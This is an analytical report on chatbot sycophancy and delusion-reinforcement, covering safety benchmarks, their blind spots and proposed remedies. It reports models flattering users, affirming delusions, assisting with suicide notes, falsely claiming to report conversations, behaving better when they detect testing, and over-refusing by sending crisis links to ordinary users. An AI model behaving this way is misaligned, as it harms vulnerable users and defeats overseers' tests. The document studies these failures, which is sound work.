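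A model can do better than others on a safety test and still be unsafe. Claude 4 came first on psychosis-bench in 2025, but in Transluce's test a year later, Opus 4, from the same family, was among the models that reinforced delusions or mania in most conversations. Claude 4 may only have been the least bad of the eight models tested in 2025. Companies have also improved at different rates, since Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1 were both fairly new when they did badly in the April 2026 study.

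### What the scores leave out

Psychosis-bench uses scripted users, so even if a model replies sensibly at turn four, the user sends the delusional message already written for turn five. The test therefore can't show whether good replies help. Simulated users who react to the model's replies are better, but they don't undergo real effects such as sleep loss. An average over many simulated users could also hide a model that behaves badly with only a few of them. One model learned to single out gullible users and still passed standard tests.

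Most of the test conversations are short. Transluce's average about 20 messages, counting both sides, while Brooks's conversation ran to more than a million words. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* found that long conversations make some models more dangerous and others safer, so short tests can underestimate or overestimate the danger. Comparing two models at only one conversation length could therefore rank the more dangerous one as safer.

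The model that researchers test also often differs from the product people use. Researchers usually reach models through the API, a connection for software developers that lacks much of what surrounds the model in a consumer app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found large differences between the API and the chat interface, and concluded that testing through the API isn't enough. Transluce, which was given access by three companies, found that the apps were not generally safer than the API, apart from showing banners with sources of help. Both findings can be true if the app makes some behaviour better and some worse. The difference matters because a test through the API alone would include neither the changes to memory in the April 2025 update nor the new system prompt that was OpenAI's first remedy.

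*CounselBench* (2025) compared AI judges with mental health professionals and found that the AI judges consistently overrated replies and missed safety problems that the professionals noticed. Transluce checked its AI judges against human labels, and *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* also had clinicians rate conversations. Such checks help, but they can't remove a bias that the human raters share, such as a liking for warm replies.

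Even a good judge can miss harm if it is shown too little of the conversation. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues gave their judge a description of the scenario but not the earlier messages, so that it would assess each turn independently. Such a judge could easily miss mild agreement that adds up over many replies.

Some harmful requests look like ordinary tasks. Transluce found that recent models almost never endorsed suicide, but would help with creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own suicide, and occasionally with farewell notes. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios (*Study*, 2026) that models "aren't great at detecting" this kind of distress.

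A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* summarises OpenAI's findings, in which GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. The findings come from OpenAI's wider safety testing, and it is unclear whether they apply to conversations about mental health. But a model might fairly easily recognise that a user who moves from loneliness to a divine mission in 12 messages is simulated.

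Developers can also train a model to score well on a test once it is public. Josh Au Yeung, who led the work on psychosis-bench, acknowledged to Clegg that companies might game such benchmarks or use them for publicity. He published his code, and Transluce released its simulated users and scoring rules. Publishing these materials lets others check the work but makes future high scores on the same tests less convincing.

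The most serious limitation is that nobody seems to have shown that better scores on safety tests mean fewer people come to harm. In psychosis-bench, models that confirmed delusions also tended to help with dangerous requests (a correlation of 0.77), but both scores measure only what the model wrote. To show a link to actual harm, researchers would need to know which model people had used and how they fared afterwards, and then see whether the models with better scores had fewer bad outcomes.

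### Whether the gap of April 2025 has closed

The best argument that the gap has closed is that OpenAI would now probably catch the most alarming behaviour from that month. A model that praised a user for stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls should do badly on the company's tests for mental health emergencies. There is also evidence of improvement from outside OpenAI. Transluce, the New York and London researchers, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* all found newer ChatGPT models safer than GPT-4o. And OpenAI has shown that it will delay a release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

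However, the new tests mostly cover users in recognisable trouble. The user with the soggy cereal cafe wasn't in a crisis, and neither is someone who wants to hear that a quarrel was entirely the other person's fault. MentalHealthBench includes some everyday conversations, but a model could do well on it and still overpraise a business plan. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found substantial levels of bad behaviour even in updated models. The upper end of Transluce's range, 36%, is also a poor result for a model released in 2026.

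OpenAI now measures how its models respond to delusions and emotional dependence, which closes the more urgent part of the gap in testing. The company has promised to block launches over such problems, but it does not appear to have published the score at which it would do so, and neither of its frameworks sets one.

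## Whether changing the training goal removes the harm

If sycophancy comes from a badly chosen training goal, a better goal should reduce it. OpenAI tried this with GPT-5, whose replies were much less sycophantic than GPT-4o's. But companies can also change a model's instructions, or the product around it, without retraining the model. If those changes reduce sycophancy about as much, the training goal matters less than the specification-failure view implies.

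### Instructions at run time

The easiest remedy is to instruct an already trained model to behave differently. Clubic's *IA : pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort ?* reports that Lorenzo de la Loza and Vijay Madisetti of the Georgia Institute of Technology tested this in a study released on 30 September 2026. Across eight models and 1,280 runs, their instructions reduced confirmation of delusions by 73.8%, or by 77% with an added self-reflection step.

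The models in the original psychosis-bench test averaged 0.91 for delusion confirmation, on a scale where 2 means amplifying the delusion. A 73.8% fall would reduce that to 0.24 and a 77% fall to 0.21, so the plain instructions seem to account for most of the reduction. According to Chrobak (2026), the Stanford team that studied quarrels found that even telling a model to begin its output with "wait a minute" made it more critical.

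These results suggest that the models can already disagree. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) tested this by taking claims that a model had affirmed in conversation and presenting them to it separately, and the model criticised them correctly.

Luthra also tried to correct models partway through a conversation. One correction, at the fourth turn, instructed the model to be honest. Another told it that its engagement had made the user more confident, and a third asked it to assess its own conduct. After each correction, the models explicitly pushed back, but they drifted back to affirming the user within a few turns. Most of the tests used one small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and the samples were small. Luthra suggests, but did not test, that a model follows its own earlier agreement, which a brief correction can't outweigh.

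This closely resembles what happened to Allan Brooks, who kept asking ChatGPT for an honest opinion and got reassurance each time. An instruction that accompanies every reply may stay effective longer than a request made mid-conversation, but simulated conversations are far too short to show whether it would still work after 300 hours.

Users can write such instructions themselves. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They found people giving the chatbot critical personas or carefully worded commands to stop it flattering them. This works only for people who suspect flattery and prefer to avoid it.

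### Rewards and training data

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the company scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. Sycophancy fell by more than half on the company's test prompts, and early measurements in live use showed a drop of 69% for free users and 75% for subscribers. Digital Trends is probably referring to these live-use figures when it reports a reduction of more than two-thirds.

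This is the best real-world evidence that changing the goal works, but GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, and OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the new reward.

A lot of bad behaviour also remained. *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations*, in Psychiatric News, describes a study in which researchers gave three versions of ChatGPT 79 prompts with psychotic content and 79 similar neutral ones. Two clinicians rated the replies. In the free version, the odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times higher for psychotic prompts than for neutral ones. GPT-5 Auto, a newer paid version, did better, but still gave less appropriate replies to psychotic prompts at nine times the rate for neutral ones.

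Progress also varies with the kind of delusion. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) tested each model on 90 matched pairs of simulated conversations, in which the user was distressed in both but delusional in only one. The commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, scored at most 0.06 points higher on delusion confirmation in the delusional conversations, while two open models scored about a full point higher. The open models did worst with spiritual and messianic delusions and best with emotional dependence. The paper suggests that safety training may cover emotional dependence more thoroughly. If so, a fix may work much better on the problems developers had in mind than on related ones.

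A partly successful fix can leave a user's delusion in place. In the New York and London study of five models, each model received a 116-message history in which a simulated user called Lee comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 tried to bring Lee back to reality. Gemini 3 Pro accepted the belief and used its terms to try to steer Lee away from dangerous acts, according to The Insider's *Чат-боты Grok, ChatGPT-4o и Gemini склонны усиливать бредовые идеи в разговоре*. Training that penalised only dangerous advice could easily produce this result, because it would not penalise the model for accepting the belief.

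### Written standards

OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when the company released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025, so a written standard isn't enough on its own. It helps if developers also reward models for meeting the standard during training or test whether they meet it before launch.

In October 2025 OpenAI extended its Model Spec to cover signs of delusion and mania. ChatGPT is now supposed to acknowledge a user's feelings without endorsing an unfounded belief. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, rules out sycophancy and accepts only reliance that a user would endorse on reflection. According to Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*, Google in April 2026 described training meant to make Gemini avoid confirming false beliefs and tactfully separate what a user has experienced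 from what is true.

The effect of any of these documents is hard to measure because companies changed their training data and tests at about the same time. The documents may be most useful as guidance on what human and AI graders should look for. Graders tend to pick the flattering reply when they judge which one a user would like, but they might not if they check whether a reply endorses an unfounded belief.

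### Changes to the product

In August 2025, shortly before it released GPT-5, OpenAI began showing reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions. The company doesn't appear to have published evidence that these reminders shorten harmful conversations. A reminder may be enough for someone who has lost track of time, but a man who thinks he has to save the world's infrastructure will probably dismiss it.

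The case for limiting a chatbot's memory is clearer. Researchers at Penn State and MIT had 38 people use a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks, and Penn State reports that stored details about a user can make a chatbot more likely to agree in long conversations. But a careful assistant would also need some of those details. Michael Lines says he had told ChatGPT about his bipolar medication, and an assistant that forgot this would have had less reason to worry when he claimed to be Jesus. A company could perhaps keep what users say about their health and discard the chatbot's earlier praise of their theories, though it would need a way to separate the two.

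In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) studied the Brooks transcript and suggests two simpler measures. The first is for companies to use the safety tools they already have. Adler found that OpenAI's own tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so the company could have detected the problem. The second is for chatbots to stop misleading users about what the product can do, as ChatGPT did when it falsely promised to report the conversation to OpenAI.

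Using such tools more widely means inspecting more private conversations. The same objection applies to the detection filters proposed in Stanford's *When AI relationships trigger ‘delusional spirals’* (2026). Software that warns only the user would be less intrusive than a system that alerts staff, but easier to ignore.

### A mode trained for long-term well-being

Anderson and colleagues propose a more thorough change, in which every major provider would offer at least one opt-in mode that aims at users' long-term well-being. Training on approval already settles three questions by default, and the new mode would settle them differently.

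| Question | Training on approval | The proposed mode |
|---|---|---|
| When to measure success | At the end of each reply | Days or weeks later, by regret, clarity or progress towards a goal |
| Whose interests count | The user's | Also those of other people, with checks on which groups get flattery and which get challenged |
| What role to play | Do as the user asks unless a safety rule applies | The user picks the role and can overrule the assistant, which must justify any disagreement |

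The roles would be a concierge who carries out requests, a collaborator who thinks through problems with the user, and a coach who challenges the user when it matters. The coach would also watch for patterns across a conversation, such as repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep or growing certainty based on weak evidence. It might first slow down and point out the pattern, then suggest outside help only if things got worse.

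Training such a mode requires a reward for outcomes that appear only later. The easiest option is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty or consider the other person's view. Researchers would still have to check that these features lead to better outcomes. The hardest option is to wait for the outcomes and use them to compare whole conversations.

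Between these is a value model, which reads part of a conversation and predicts the outcome. Let $\Phi(s)$ be its estimate, at point $s$ in the conversation, of the chance that the user will be glad of the result a month later. Developers can then add to the reward for each reply the change

$$\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

A comforting reply that lowers the estimated chance of the user ending up glad from 50% to 40% immediately reduces the assistant's reward by 0.1. A frank question that raises the estimate from 40% to 60% adds 0.2. If the user does end up glad, which counts as 1, the final step adds the remaining 0.4. The total is 0.5, the outcome minus the first estimate, and any other route to the same outcome would give the same total. The assistant gets quick feedback, but it can't collect extra reward by raising the user's prospects and then letting them fall. Anderson and colleagues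 point out that this technique helps work out which replies deserve credit, but somebody still has to choose the right outcome.

They would measure outcomes through voluntary follow-ups, with questions about the particular decision and questionnaires such as the PERMA Profiler, which covers emotions, relationships and meaning. They would first use the results to evaluate the mode, and would use them in training only once researchers had validated them. Providers would also repeat the same tests after each major update.

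Critics object that such data would be too sparse, noisy and private. Sparseness may be the smallest of these problems for a large company. If 1% of 900 million users agreed to follow-ups and 30% of those replied, there would be 2.7 million answers. Bias is a bigger worry, because people in the worst trouble may be the least likely to respond, and people the assistant has won over may report that they are doing well. Anderson and colleagues still consider such data a better guide than engagement.

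Another weakness of the proposal is that people have to choose the mode. Someone who knows he seeks reassurance may pick a coach, but the man who thinks his colleagues are plotting against him probably won't, because he thinks he is already getting an honest opinion. The default assistant therefore still has to be reasonably safe.

### What happened when ChatGPT became cooler

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained that the new model was curt and cold, and some described losing GPT-4o as losing a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The following week the company said it was making GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question", and reported that its tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

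OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but given the size of ChatGPT's audience, that was probably several hundred thousand people.

Withdrawing GPT-4o itself harmed some of its users. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists vulnerability to "product sunsetting", when the maker discontinues a product, among the traits that can make AI companions harmful. The best argument for withdrawing it anyway is that keeping it available would have let more people become attached to it, including people whom it was making ill. Long notice and a gentle ending might reduce the distress. Knox and colleagues mention the Tamagotchi, a digital pet of the 1990s. Children were upset when theirs died, but some Tamagotchis had a gentler ending in which they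 grew up, found a partner and moved out.

The protests show that a company can lose customers' goodwill by correcting sycophancy, but not that most users wanted flattery. GPT-5 also wrote shorter replies and arrived without warning, and users who were content with it had little reason to post.

Retiring GPT-4o didn't end dependence on chatbots. Hindustan Times reports that in an American Psychological Association survey of more than 1,200 psychologists in April 2026, 36% said patients had become dependent on a chatbot and 15% said patients had developed distorted thinking or delusions. Some of those patients may have developed these problems while GPT-4o was still available.

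### Warmth, accuracy and needless contradiction

OpenAI's attempt to make GPT-5 warm but not sycophantic can work only if warmth can be separated from sycophancy. An earlier paper called *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic*, which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher published in 2025, gives some reason to doubt this. They trained five models to reply more warmly and found error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks where mistakes matter, such as medical questions. The warmer models were also more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, so a developer might not have noticed the problem.

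That is a real drawback, but the training rewarded warmth without also rewarding accuracy, and rewarding both might work better. Warmth and approval also seem to affect users differently. In the *Science* experiments, a friendlier tone didn't make people surer that they were in the right, but approval of their conduct did. Anderson and colleagues make the same distinction between supporting a person and endorsing what the person believes.

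A company can also overcorrect. Suppose users make 100 claims, of which 70 are true. The table compares three invented assistants.

| Assistant | False claims endorsed (of 30) | True claims disputed (of 70) | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with everything | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Disputes half of all claims at random | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Disputes 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones | 6 | 7 | 87 |

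The second assistant would look twice as good as the first on a test that contained only false user claims, although it is wrong far more often overall. Sycophancy tests therefore need plenty of cases where the user is right.

Contradicting people can be especially harmful when they are unwell. In remarks that Slashdot reposted, Hamilton Morrin, one of the psychiatrists behind the "amplification spiral" account, warns that people with delusional beliefs tend to withdraw when told outright that they are wrong. *The Psychogenic Machine* accordingly recommends training models to counter delusions without confrontation. Some odd experiences are not delusions, and *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) notes that people who have brief anomalous experiences need reassurance that these are common and help with the distress. An assistant that gave a crisis line number to everyone who once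 heard a voice while falling asleep would frighten many healthy people.

Some users already report false alarms. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) describes a Reddit user who tried to correct ChatGPT's factual errors and repeatedly received links to a mental health crisis line. In their study, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana found that people dealing with trauma or isolation often seek affirmation on purpose, and they argue that removing it entirely may be misguided. They are probably right about affirming feelings, but their evidence is what people wrote on Reddit, which can't show whether affirming those people's beliefs helped them.

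There is some evidence that a chatbot can disagree productively. DebunkBot, which researchers from Cornell, MIT and Carnegie Mellon built to discuss conspiracy theories, asks people why they hold a belief, then offers evidence on those reasons and admits what isn't yet known. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that the chatbot countered beliefs about two recent political shootings in experiments with 1,514 American adults. The participants weren't psychotic, and delusions are by definition harder to shift. But the method is much closer to what Morrin's warning calls for than flat contradiction is.

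### Who decides what is good for the user

The objection in principle is that a company optimising for well-being has to decide what well-being is. People disagree about whether to leave a marriage, take medication or spend their savings on an invention, and an assistant that nudged hundreds of millions of them towards one answer would have alarming influence. OpenAI or Anthropic might also come to define well-being in a way that suits its business.

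One reply is that companies already make such choices. A company that rewards thumbs-up clicks treats a user's immediate reaction as what matters, without asking users whether they agree. Knox and colleagues add that giving people what they want now can work against what they want on reflection, as when you hand a cigarette to a friend who is trying to quit. The reply answers the charge that only the well-being mode imposes values, but it leaves open which of two conflicting wishes a company should serve.

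Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", where users authorise a system to hold them to their own goals, from "technocratic imposition", where somebody else sets the goals. Anderson and colleagues build consent into their mode by letting users choose a role and overrule the assistant. They would also require companies to disclose what each mode optimises, so that outsiders could check it. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people, and want those audited too.

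Consent is hardest to obtain from someone in the middle of a psychotic episode. Psychiatry partly addresses this with advance statements, in which patients who are well write down how they want others to treat them if they fall ill. A user with bipolar disorder could similarly tell an assistant to challenge any grand plans if he stops sleeping, and not to let him cancel the instruction that night. This would respect his judgement better than a rule written by a company. But it wouldn't help people who don't yet know they are at risk.
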